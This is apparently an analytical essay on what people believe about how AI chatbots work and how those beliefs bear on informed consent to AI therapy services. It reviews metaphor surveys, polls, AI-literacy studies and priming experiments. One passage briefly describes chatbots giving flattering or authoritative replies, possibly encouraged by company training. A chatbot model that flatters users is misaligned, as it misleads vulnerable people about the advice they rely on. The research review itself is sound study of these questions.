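They scored warmth, meaning friendliness and good intentions, differently. They used a second model to turn each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. They did the same for words that earlier studies had rated as warm or cold, then subtracted the average cold list from the average warm one to get a direction from cold to warm. Each metaphor's score, between −1 and 1, shows how closely its list points in that direction. They scored competence the same way.

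Over the study period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines.

The scores are crude. The method counted "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Errors like these may cancel out over thousands of answers, but they make the score a poor guide to what any one person thinks. The 41% is also hard to interpret because the scale passes through zero, so a small change from a low starting point can be a large percentage.

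Some of the rise may come from changes in who answered. A new group of about 1,000 people took part each month. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the share of white participants fell from 74% to 56%, and the share of women rose from 49% to 58%. Non-white participants and women both gave more human-like metaphors, so this shift would raise the human-likeness score even if nobody had changed their mind. The trend in human-likeness is strong, and I don't expect the shift to explain all of it, but following the same people over time would be a better test.

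### Metaphors and trust

After giving a metaphor for AI, participants rated how much they trusted it to be accurate, to be safe and to benefit most people. They also rated their willingness to use it in five ways, including relying on its information, letting it use their data and sharing their feelings with it, all of which using a therapy chatbot requires.

Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than their other answers would predict, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Comparing AI to a friend, teacher, assistant or library was also associated with higher trust, apparently because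 those metaphors scored high on warmth or competence.

Three per cent is so little that knowing a patient thinks of AI as a robot would barely help a clinic predict whether they trust it. The warmth score predicts trust better, but partly because someone who calls AI "a wise old friend" has already expressed approval of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that thinking up a metaphor first may have influenced people's later ratings. Their data can't establish whether seeing AI as magical makes people more willing to accept it.

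### The look-up idea

A metaphor leaves open what a person thinks happens after they press "send". In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research put that question to 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their public data, gives the results:

- 45% thought the AI was looking up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% thought it was guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it had learned.
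- 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a human in the background was writing each answer.

With four options, random guessing would give each about 25%, so the 28% who chose next-word prediction may include many who didn't know the answer. Guessing can't explain the 45%. The 6% is harder to interpret, because a few people in every hundred seem to have answered carelessly or as a joke. On an easier question about what chatbots do, 5% said they mainly play video games and another 5% said they control robots. But like the patient who thought the doctor wanted to sketch his blood, anyone who sincerely believes that a human writes the replies has not agreed to what is being offered.

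Regular users of AI did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Kempton's thermostat owners kept a false theory because it mostly worked for them, and people probably keep believing that AI looks up answers for the same reason. A user types a question and gets a relevant answer, just as they would from a good database.

People who think a chatbot reads from a database can misjudge how its answers might be wrong. Suppose a woman with this belief asks a health chatbot how much of a medicine she can safely take. She will assume that somebody entered the figure and that the main danger is an out-of-date entry. She won't expect the chatbot to give a dose that appears in no source, or a different dose if she asks again tomorrow. Unlike someone who thinks of AI as magic, she has a mechanism in mind, but it leads her to expect the wrong kinds of failure. Her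 mistake matters to her consent because she would probably want to check the dose if she learned how the chatbot produced it.

People can also make the opposite error. The 21% who chose the script believe that AI replies with canned lines, and the same belief could lead the man with low mood to refuse his course.

Only 51% of those polled knew that "hallucination", applied to AI, means making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that the AI is overwhelmed by too many questions. The question partly tested vocabulary, since someone may have caught a chatbot inventing a book title without having heard the term. Users again did no better than non-users (49% against 52%).

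The survey's answer key needs some care, because "looking up" is partly true of many services. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) also counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception. Lin argues that people confuse how developers train a model with what the finished product does, which may include searching the web or querying a database. Someone who asks a chatbot about this morning's news and gets an answer with links is right to think it looked something up.

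The poll had no option for a system that searches first and then writes. A respondent who understood this had to choose between the database option and the guessing option, each only partly right. The 45% who chose the database option therefore probably include some people who reasonably understand how a chatbot that can search works. But the option's phrase "exact answer" is wrong even for those chatbots, because the model can misreport what the search found.

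A question about how AI learns to write had a similar problem. The accepted answer, that it read huge amounts of text, drew 39% of responses. Another 23% of respondents thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. That is wrong as a full account, but developers do also train models on example questions and answers. The belief that programmers had written down rules for how to write, held by 33%, is harder to defend. It expresses the same idea as the robot metaphor in Cheng and colleagues' study, and was about four times as common.

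### Confidence and knowledge

A clinic would learn very little by asking people whether they understand how AI works. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, 59% said they understood the basics, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, respondents scored 48% on average, about what random guessing would produce if those were the only two answers allowed.

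Daily users were much more confident but hardly more accurate. Among them, 82% said they understood the basics, and the group's average score was 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI raises confidence considerably faster than knowledge. But the researchers compared different people at one time, so the pattern may also arise because confident people are more likely to start using AI. They drew a non-random sample from an online panel and weighted it to match the population. Even so, people's claims to understand AI seem to be as poor a guide to what they will assume as Bill's claim to know nothing about thermostats was.

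### What people say when interviewers ask them to explain

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) sorts 18 users' interview accounts of how ChatGPT produces a reply into three groups, one labelled "ChatGPT is magic". The label is the researchers' own. The four people in that group described a message going into a model or a database and an output coming back, with little in between. One called it a black box and added, "I just use it." She had no theory of how ChatGPT works, which is different from believing it is supernatural.

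Eight of the 18 treated ChatGPT as a "super searcher", so the idea that AI looks up answers was the most common here too, two years before the Searchlight poll. Another six thought of it as a "stochastic parrot", a nickname for a system that strings words together by probability.

One member of the super-searcher group believed that users' conversations would become part of ChatGPT's knowledge base. Lin separates three places where information can be stored: the model's weights, the text of the current conversation, and outside storage such as logs. A chat does not change the weights while it is happening, so this user was wrong about the mechanism. The user still had a good reason to be careful about what to type, because a company may keep the logs and use them to train a later model.

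People also mix these ideas. Four interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes data from the internet, and also mentioned predictive algorithms. A single-answer multiple-choice question would miss part of what each of them thought.

A person's picture of AI sometimes becomes clear only when the system does something odd. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, in research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, people with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated nonsensical answers as errors and carried on, while novices thought the system had chosen to give them and found them uncanny and frightening. A person in distress who gets a garbled reply from a therapy chatbot could react as the novices did, and a warning that "the system may make errors" might not prepare them for it.

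Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) were similarly divided over flattering or authoritative replies. Some read them as the chatbot's attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. Both views can distract from the company, whose training and instructions may have made the flattery more likely. Someone deciding whether to take an AI coach's advice would find it more useful to know about the company's influence than to know whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

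The company disappeared altogether from some of the drawings that Wang and colleagues collected. When their 21 participants drew what happened to their data during a hotel booking with Google's Gemini, they produced four different pictures:

- Four people drew the chatbot as the key player, which collects their details and passes them to Google.
- Four drew it as a medium, a window through which they were really dealing with Google.
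- Four treated Gemini and Google as one and the same.
- Nine drew it as an agent that sends their details straight to the booking service, and left Google out.

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the agent picture. They showed their details going from ChatGPT to Expedia and left out OpenAI. This is close to Rosa's mistake, because it omits a company that may hold what the user types. Wang and colleagues consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate.

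Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link the difference to the simpler picture, but eight of the nine people who held the same simple agent picture of Gemini still had concerns about it. Familiarity with Expedia and suspicion of Google would explain the gap at least as well. One participant refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy, and another was reassured by seeing the name of Expedia, which she already knew.

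If that is right, a familiar logo could reassure people more than it should. A hospital's name on a therapy app may lead patients to think the hospital holds their messages when another company does. The interviews are only suggestive, because participants used a made-up traveller's details instead of their own private information.

### Saying "genie" and believing in one

Cheng and colleagues asked for metaphors rather than beliefs, so a participant who called AI a genie did not necessarily believe that it was one. Some of the supernatural metaphors describe AI fairly accurately. One participant chose the golem, a clay figure from Jewish folklore, because "It imitates life, but has none of its own". The participant explained that the golem acts on its creator's will and has no intelligence or will itself. That person would be less likely than George to forget that a company's instructions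 shape the replies, although they also expected the golem to turn on its creator.

The participant who described a wizard in a library of spells used magical language for something very like the idea that AI looks things up. Another compared AI to the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. The software grouped this comparison with the genies, but the participant was worried about AI gaining control of everything from behind the scenes.

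Ordinary comparisons can hide bigger mistakes. One American likened AI to an encyclopedia of "all the existing information in the universe", and a Turkish pupil likened it to a dictionary "because it knows the meaning of everything". Anyone who took either comparison literally would rely on AI far too much. So we can't use the 6% who chose something supernatural as a count of the people whose consent is in doubt, because some of the other 94% belong in that group.

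The fall in search-engine metaphors shows the same gap between what people compare AI to and how they think it works. By August 2024, fewer people were comparing AI to a search engine and more were comparing it to a teacher. A year later, the most popular answer in the Searchlight poll was still that AI looks up answers. These findings are compatible because a teacher can also be someone who has the answers stored away. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants said AI was like a professor "because it always has the answer".

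People's beliefs about AI affect what they expect to happen when they use it, so a clinic could ask about those expectations. It could ask patients whether the AI would give the same answer tomorrow, whether it could be wrong about a dose, who might read their messages, and whether it would notice if they were getting worse. Maya would answer yes to the last question, whatever metaphor she chose for AI.

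One participant compared AI to a fairy godmother and listed things it could help with, including "how to better your mental and physical health". The comparison might be a joke, a compliment or a plan to rely on AI for treatment. It would help to ask what the participant would do if AI's advice made them feel worse.

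## Whether people who see AI as magical accept it more readily

In most of the seven studies Tully and colleagues ran, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Two of the studies also measured whether AI seemed magical to people, and those who knew less were more likely to say it did. The differences are mostly modest, and the studies do not establish that seeing AI as magical makes people more willing to use it. Calling AI a fairy godmother may make someone more ready to take its advice, or it may just be a friendly way to talk.

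The researchers discovered by accident that people who know less about AI are keener on it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI* (2025), Chiara Longoni explains that they had written a test of AI knowledge for another project. They assumed the result was a mistake and repeated the study until they believed it. Other people also expected the opposite. Of 301 online participants, 64% predicted that people with more knowledge would want to use AI more, and all 36 executives the team asked at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

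### How the researchers measured knowledge and magic

AI literacy here means knowledge measured by tests with right and wrong answers. The team wrote one test of 25 multiple-choice questions, with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Two AI systems wrote a second test of 17 questions, based on a published list of skills. The questions cover topics such as which of four things does not run on AI (a basic calculator) and what training data is for. Some have less to do with AI, such as one about who may not receive a patient's records under a US privacy law. None covers whether a chatbot can invent an answer, or who can read what a user types to it. Someone could therefore score highly without knowing the material facts about a therapy app.

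The researchers measured how magical AI seemed to people by asking how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and "Artificial intelligence has an air of mystique". These statements are about how AI seems, so a person can agree with them without expecting AI to do anything impossible.

Tully and colleagues propose that knowing less about AI makes people more willing to use it. In their account, when AI does something that seems to need a human quality, people who don't understand how it does this find it magical. They feel awe, which makes them want to use AI.

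The table gives the size of the link in each study, comparing people who got several more questions right with those who got fewer.

| Study | Participants | What they rated | How higher scorers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four positive statements about AI | Twice the national score for AI talent: 6 percentage points lower |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments, 1 to 5 | 10 more correct out of 25: half a point lower |
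| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool, 1 to 5 | 5 more correct out of 17: half a point lower |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Human or AI for five tasks, 1 to 7 | 10 more correct out of 25: one point lower |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The statements from Study 1, 1 to 7 | 5 more correct out of 17: 0.2 points lower |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Human or AI for 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | 10 more correct out of 25: half a point lower |
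| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Human or AI for ten tasks, 1 to 7 | 5 more correct out of 17: 0.6 points lower for tasks that seem to need human qualities, 0.4 points higher for other tasks |

On the students' scale, 2 meant using the chatbot only for ideas and 3 meant letting it write a first draft. A difference of ten correct answers on the test corresponds to only half of that step. Test scores account for about 5% of the variation in the students' answers, about 10% in Study 4 and about 0.5% in Study 5. A clinic that tested its patients' knowledge of AI still couldn't predict very accurately who would accept a chatbot.

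The country comparison is the least useful evidence about individuals. It has only 27 data points, each a national average. Suppose that in every country the people who know most about AI are the keenest on it, but that countries with large technology industries are warier overall. The national averages would then suggest that knowledge makes people warier, even though the opposite was true within every country. The "talent" score also combines measures such as AI job titles, coding activity and course enrolments, so it reflects a country's specialists more than its typical patient. When the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy, the link shrank by about 40%. The opinion data came from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

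### Lower expectations and greater willingness

In Study 5, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were slightly more receptive to it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. Participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane, and answered questions about four fears, such as AI turning against humans. On seven-point scales, those who got five fewer knowledge questions right rated AI about a third of a point less capable and feared it almost half a point more. When the researchers held capability and fear constant, the link between low knowledge and receptivity grew stronger. Overrating AI's performance therefore doesn't seem to explain why people who know little about it are more receptive, so honest performance figures from a clinic may not make them less so.

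The capability result is less certain than the rest, because in a follow-up with 203 people and 26 tasks, low scorers rated AI no more or less capable than high scorers did. In another follow-up, with 202 people, low scorers thought it less ethical to give these tasks to AI. So none of the three samples supports the idea that people who know less about AI accept it because they think it is more capable or more ethical to use.

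This is evidence that Maya, who expected the chatbot to sense a relapse, isn't typical, but it isn't conclusive. The studies compared people's ratings with each other's, not with the facts, so low and high scorers may both have overrated AI. Someone can also doubt that AI could pilot a plane and still trust it to notice despair. The fear questions were about humanity's future, which a person can worry about while happily using an app.

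Awe also affects consent differently from a false belief. A patient can be in awe of a chatbot and still know that it misses some relapses. Her consent could then meet even Faden and Beauchamp's standard, which requires the most understanding. Awe would be a problem if it kept her from taking in a warning about missed relapses, or led her to assume that the warning was about less capable machines. Nobody in these studies received a warning, so the studies don't show whether awe has either effect.

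The findings could tempt a company to encourage awe. Tully and colleagues suggest that marketing to less knowledgeable consumers may work better if it promotes "an aura of magic" by stressing how the AI emulates human characteristics. They also write that companies should not exploit these consumers, and they warn in their webinar slides that people with low AI literacy "may be susceptible to AI hype". For a therapy chatbot, such marketing could easily become exploitation. An advertisement implying that the chatbot feels for its users would create a false belief, and on Millum and Bromwich's account the operator would then have to correct it.

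### Whether magic is the cause

The evidence for the chain comes mainly from mediation analysis, a way of splitting a link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. In Study 4, it works like this:

total link = (a × b) + c

Here *a* is the change in perceived magic for each extra correct answer, *b* is the change in receptivity for each extra point of perceived magic among people with equal knowledge, and *c* is the remaining link between knowledge and receptivity. The researchers estimated *a* × *b* on 10,000 random resamplings of their data and checked whether the range of plausible values excluded zero.

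In one study, receptivity to AI fell by 0.10 points for each correct answer about AI, and seeing AI as magical accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of that fall. Even if this path is causal, it explains only roughly 10% to 30% of the link in that study. In Study 5, the path through magic and then awe was between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with a total of 0.04. A path can be as large as the total if another effect offsets it. Here, people who knew more rated AI as more capable, which probably made them more receptive.

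The results would fit equally well if accepting AI caused people to see it as magical. People who already enjoy using AI may call it magical as a compliment, much as people in the metaphor survey who called AI a wise friend were already expressing approval. A third factor, such as a habit of agreeing with survey statements, could also produce both answers. The researchers measured knowledge, sense of magic and willingness in one sitting and did not manipulate any of them, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Longoni told The Capitol Forum that the work is "purely descriptive", and the paper leaves the effects of learning more about AI to later research.

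Study 7 is a better test because the researchers randomly varied the tasks. Half the participants rated tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinion column. The other half rated tasks in the same fields that don't seem to need those qualities, such as checking a news outlet's sources. If the proposed chain is right, the link should disappear for the second kind of task, since fact-checking does not look magical. Instead, the link reversed for those tasks, and people who knew more were more favorable toward AI.

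That supports the theory, but the study did not measure whether people saw AI as magical. People who know more about AI may instead have firmer views about which tasks suit it. Based on the published figures, a typical high scorer was about 1.7 points less receptive to AI for the human-seeming tasks than for the others, compared with about 0.6 points for a typical low scorer. The smaller gap may only reflect low scorers' uncertainty about which tasks suit AI.

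Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on the test and lands near the middle of every rating scale. A middling answer looks like openness to AI on tasks where most people prefer a human, and like reluctance where most prefer AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, such as subtracting 4 from 12, and in Study 6 they removed people who admitted to answering at random. These steps make it unlikely that carelessness explains everything, though such simple checks won't catch every careless respondent.

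In one study, the team tried to make AI seem more magical. They asked 1,032 Americans how likely they were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Half, chosen at random, read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI music, and the other half read about its "practical and efficient" world. Willingness was almost identical in the two groups, and the wording did not significantly change the link between willingness and knowledge of AI. The test is weak because a few adjectives may not have changed how magical anyone found AI, but it is the team's only study that tried to change the supposed cause of acceptance.

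### What people had actually used

Most of these studies asked about preferences, but Study 3 asked what people had used in the past six months, which is closer to a real decision. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed Study 3's data and reproduced the overall link, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four tools: image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps for things like sleep and meditation.

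The link was strong for the four non-text tools. Each additional standard deviation of knowledge, or a little over two correct answers, multiplied the odds of having used one by 0.68. That is equivalent to a drop from a 50% chance of having used a tool to about 40%. For writing assistants, the odds ratio was 0.94, which is close to no difference and could easily be due to chance.

The result for writing assistants also depends on which factors the analysis adjusts for. The first version adjusted for age, income, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and gender. When Inouzhe Valdes switched to the original study's adjustments, which include readiness to adopt new technology, people who knew more about AI used writing assistants less often, but they were still not clearly less likely to have tried one. The link for the non-text tools remained under both sets of adjustments.

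The reanalysis weakens the finding for the tools most relevant to this kind of help, because a therapy chatbot has more in common with a writing assistant than with an image generator. Health apps are also relevant, but the analysis groups them with the three other non-text tools and gives no separate figure for them. Between 65% and 78% of participants had never used each non-text tool, so random clicking would also have been recorded mostly as use. Inouzhe Valdes planned the split between text and non-text tools after seeing the original results and did not examine whether people saw AI as magical.

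### Willingness to use AI for health

One of the ten pairs of tasks in Study 7 was about healthcare. It matched a human-seeming task, end-of-life care and counselling, with analysing medical test results. If the general pattern holds, people who know little about AI should be more willing than people who know more to have it counsel them, but less willing to have it analyse their test results. The researchers averaged the results across all ten pairs, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for healthcare.

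Of the health studies here, *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* (Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues, 2026) most clearly tested people's knowledge, though it concerned a different kind of help. The researchers gave 300 people a 31-question test and asked them to choose between systems that detect falls and heart attacks at home. Most preferred AI to relatives or a care service for processing the data, but people who knew more were less likely to. Those who scored two standard deviations higher on the test had 42% lower odds of preferring AI.

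That agrees with the direction of Tully and colleagues' results but doesn't fit their explanation well. Detecting from sensor data that someone has fallen seems to need no human warmth or humour, so on their account people who knew more should have been keener on AI. Also, when expressed as a probability, the difference was about 11 percentage points and no longer statistically significant, and the full set of predictors did little better than using no predictors. Some participants may have chosen AI because they didn't want their family watching them.

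The evidence differs again for chatbots and sensitive topics. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and taking questions or a psychologist's letter to an AI chatbot. AI literacy did not significantly predict whether they intended to use the chatbot, but it did predict slightly more willingness to share personal information with it. People who felt confident about finding health information online were slightly less willing to share. The paper's discussion says that people with lower AI literacy were less likely to use chatbots, but its results do not support this.

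Beets and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking people how good they thought they were at tasks such as recognising AI. Their result is therefore about confidence, which can be misplaced, as the daily users in the Rutgers survey showed. If people share more because they feel they understand AI, some may be making Rosa's mistake, while others may have checked the privacy settings and be right to feel safe. The study didn't measure confidence in a way that could separate these two groups.

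Several other surveys found that people who feel knowledgeable are more accepting:

- In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 200 people who rated their own AI literacy more highly also tended to find such agents more acceptable (a correlation of 0.37).
- Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries, and those who called themselves AI experts trusted medical AI more.
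- In *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, respondents with greater digital health literacy were more likely to be comfortable with AI in their care.

An older American poll is consistent with this. In a Pew Research Center (2023) survey, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI, and Healthcare Dive reported that discomfort was more common among people who had heard little or nothing about AI.

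Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how studies measure AI literacy. How much people know about AI is nearly unrelated to how much they think they know. Among Jagemann and colleagues' participants, tested and self-rated knowledge correlated at only 0.12. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes the two as often weakly related or unrelated, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, report a similar misalignment. A confident person may welcome AI while a knowledgeable one hesitates, so findings about "AI literacy" can depend on which of the two qualities a survey measures. This can't be the whole explanation, because self-rated knowledge made no clear difference to the German participants' choices.

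Some kinds of knowledge about AI may also raise acceptance while others lower it. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with more understanding of AI ethics judged uses of AI less acceptable. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness to use AI-powered products* describes two ways literacy affects willingness, through the risks people see in AI and through the social good they expect from it. A course on AI could therefore make one patient more willing to use a chatbot and another less, depending on what each learned.

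Many people also turn to AI for health help because it is available. PBS describes younger and lower-income Americans using it to fill gaps in their care, and quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and doesn't always have time to see a doctor about something minor. She could find a chatbot useful without seeing AI as magical. Any study that attributes people's acceptance of AI to seeing it as magical therefore has to rule out limited access to care as the explanation.

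### From willingness to consent

These studies measured receptivity to AI, not consent. People consent to a particular offer, but the participants rated tasks, statements or imagined situations, or reported what they had used. A person who rates AI 6 out of 7 for planning a date has not agreed to let it plan one. None of the studies recorded what participants understood about a real service when they accepted or refused it.

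The finding that people with low AI literacy are more receptive doesn't establish that their consent is worse. Someone may fail the 25-question test because he has never heard of Python, yet know exactly what his therapy app does with his messages. A programmer may pass the test and still turn the app down because she wrongly believes it can only recite a script.

To connect the two, researchers would have to follow people through an actual decision, such as whether to take up the six-week chatbot course. They would need to:

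1. Ask, before the offer, how magical AI seems and what people expect from this service, including whether it would notice a relapse and who could read their messages. Even basic questions would be worth asking. In *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, 43% of 9,337 people who had heard of AI chatbots said that these are "powered by human intelligence".
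2. Explain the service, then test what people have understood.
3. Record who accepts and who refuses, along with how badly they need help and how long they would wait for a human therapist.
4. Correct the remaining mistakes for a randomly chosen half, and let everyone reconsider.

If more people changed their minds in the half whose mistakes were corrected, those mistakes had been affecting their decisions. If the change was largest among people who had seen AI as magical, that would show a link between seeing AI that way and uninformed consent, which existing studies leave open. The researchers would also need to measure health literacy, because people with different levels of it use new information differently. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, learning that an AI device performed well raised the chance of trusting it by 22 percentage points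 among people with high reading health literacy and by 11 points among those with low.

Some patients would answer every question correctly and sign up while still calling the chatbot magical, and their awe would not be a reason to doubt their consent.

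## Experiments that change what people believe about an AI before they use it

Researchers can test whether a belief about AI makes a difference by randomly assigning people to be given different beliefs. Comparing people who already find AI magical with people who don't cannot show this. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized experiment of this kind with a chatbot that offered mental health support.

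### One chatbot, three descriptions

The researchers told one group of participants that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative. According to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, the third group heard that it would try to manipulate them into buying its service. All 310 participants then chatted for about half an hour and rated the chatbot. About half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

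Most people who were told that the chatbot was caring or had no motives believed it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the first group and 79% of the second believed what they were told, compared with only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Axios gives 24% for this last group but mentions only the GPT-3 chatbot, so the two figures may count different people.

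The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7, that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report for each description.

| Chatbot and rating | "Caring" | "No motives" | "Manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
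| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: effective in giving mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

With GPT-3, people who heard that the chatbot cared rated its advice almost a point higher than those who heard that it had no motives. The manipulative description lowered trust but hardly changed what people thought of the advice. With ELIZA, the descriptions made no clear difference to any of these ratings. Participants agreed strongly that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, and describing it as caring apparently didn't make up for that.

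GPT-3 is several generations behind current models. If people keep believing a description of an AI only when its replies are plausible, descriptions may have a larger effect now that replies are more plausible. Or the effect may be smaller, because many more people have used a chatbot and formed their own opinion.

None of the three descriptions would be a good basis for consent to a commercial service. "No motives" is closest to the truth about a language model, but it leaves out the company's motives.

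### How the conversations diverged

The researchers also used two software tools to score how positive or negative each message was. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who think the AI cares write to it more positively, and it then replies more positively. Pataranutaporn gave Scientific American the same explanation and added that suspicion has the opposite effect.

The detailed results support the negative half of this account better than the positive half. When people thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's became more negative as the conversation went on, according to both tools. When people thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive according to one tool. The people's own messages showed no clear trend on either tool, though they may have been friendlier from the start.

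These comparisons also group people by the motive they saw in the chatbot after the conversation, which did not always match the researchers' description. A person could have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the chat went badly. Random assignment therefore supports the finding that the descriptions changed people's ratings, but the feedback loop is only a plausible explanation of how the conversations went.

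If the loop is real, a false belief about an AI can become partly true because the person acts on it. The man with low mood might expect a cold machine, type short and hostile messages, and get less useful replies than another patient using the same app. The clinic could tell him accurately how much the course had helped other people and still give him a poor idea of how much it would help him.

### Believing that an AI can feel or act for itself

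Calling a chatbot "caring" could mean that it has feelings, that it acts on its own initiative, or both. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the two ideas, defining autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. They first ran three pilot studies with 374 people, who defined the terms, ranked the abilities that go with each and tried out the descriptions. Participants included free will among the marks of sentience, so the two ideas already overlapped in the pilots.

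In four further experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an invented office assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the same breeze. Comparison groups read that Corion could not do these things.

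The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256 people) varied only sentience. The table shows how much each description raised the average rating.

| What people rated | Told Corion was autonomous | Told Corion was sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy, 0 to 100 | 63 points | 37 points |
| Corion's sentience, 0 to 100 | 30 points | 63 points |
| Corion's mind, 0 to 100 | 28 points | 45 points |
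| Harm from AI in general, 1 to 7 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Whether fairness applies to AI, 1 to 7 | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Support for banning advanced AI, 1 to 7 | No clear change | 0.6 points |

The two 63-point changes mostly show that people had read the description, so the changes in the other ability are more informative. Participants in the second experiment read nothing about whether Corion could set its own goals, but those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy 37 points higher. An advertisement saying that a therapy chatbot "feels for you" might similarly lead people to assume that it would act if they were in danger. Pauketat and colleagues did not test this, but that assumption would be a serious mistake for someone like Maya, who relied on the chatbot to sense a relapse.

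The other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the descriptions. Autonomy again made AI seem more harmful, but sentience no longer did. The effect of sentience on support for bans reversed in the third experiment and disappeared in the fourth, so the 0.6-point effect in the table is not dependable. On average across all measures, sentience changed ratings by 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy by 0.70. These averages combine very large effects on how people saw Corion with much smaller effects on their attitudes to AI in general.

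No participant used Corion or decided whether to accept its help. The descriptions were also more extreme than anything a clinic would write; in one, Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities".

More ordinary descriptions can have effects that we wouldn't expect from the caring-chatbot experiment. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), about 470 people watched either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Only the companion video changed which mental abilities people thought the models had. But people who saw it trusted the models' outputs less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). People may find a companion pleasant to talk to and still prefer a tool when they want a correct answer. A therapy chatbot has to be good at both, so calling it a companion could make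 people trust it more as something to talk to but less as a source of correct answers.

### Descriptions that attract people and descriptions that keep them

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) chose the metaphors and assigned them at random, whereas participants in the surveys supplied their own. In their first study, 140 people planned a trip with a travel bot. Some read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", which suggest competence. Others read that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a fifth group read no comparison. Five customer-support workers secretly typed the bot's replies without knowing which description each person had seen.

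Before the chat, people expected a bot described as competent to be easier to use. Afterwards, the pattern reversed. People who had read a low-competence description rated their willingness to keep using the bot at 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42 for those who had read a high-competence one. The researchers found no significant differences in the language of the conversations, so they attribute the gap to expectations. People who expect a bot to have the skills of a toddler are more impressed when it can book flights than people who expect the skills of a trained professional.

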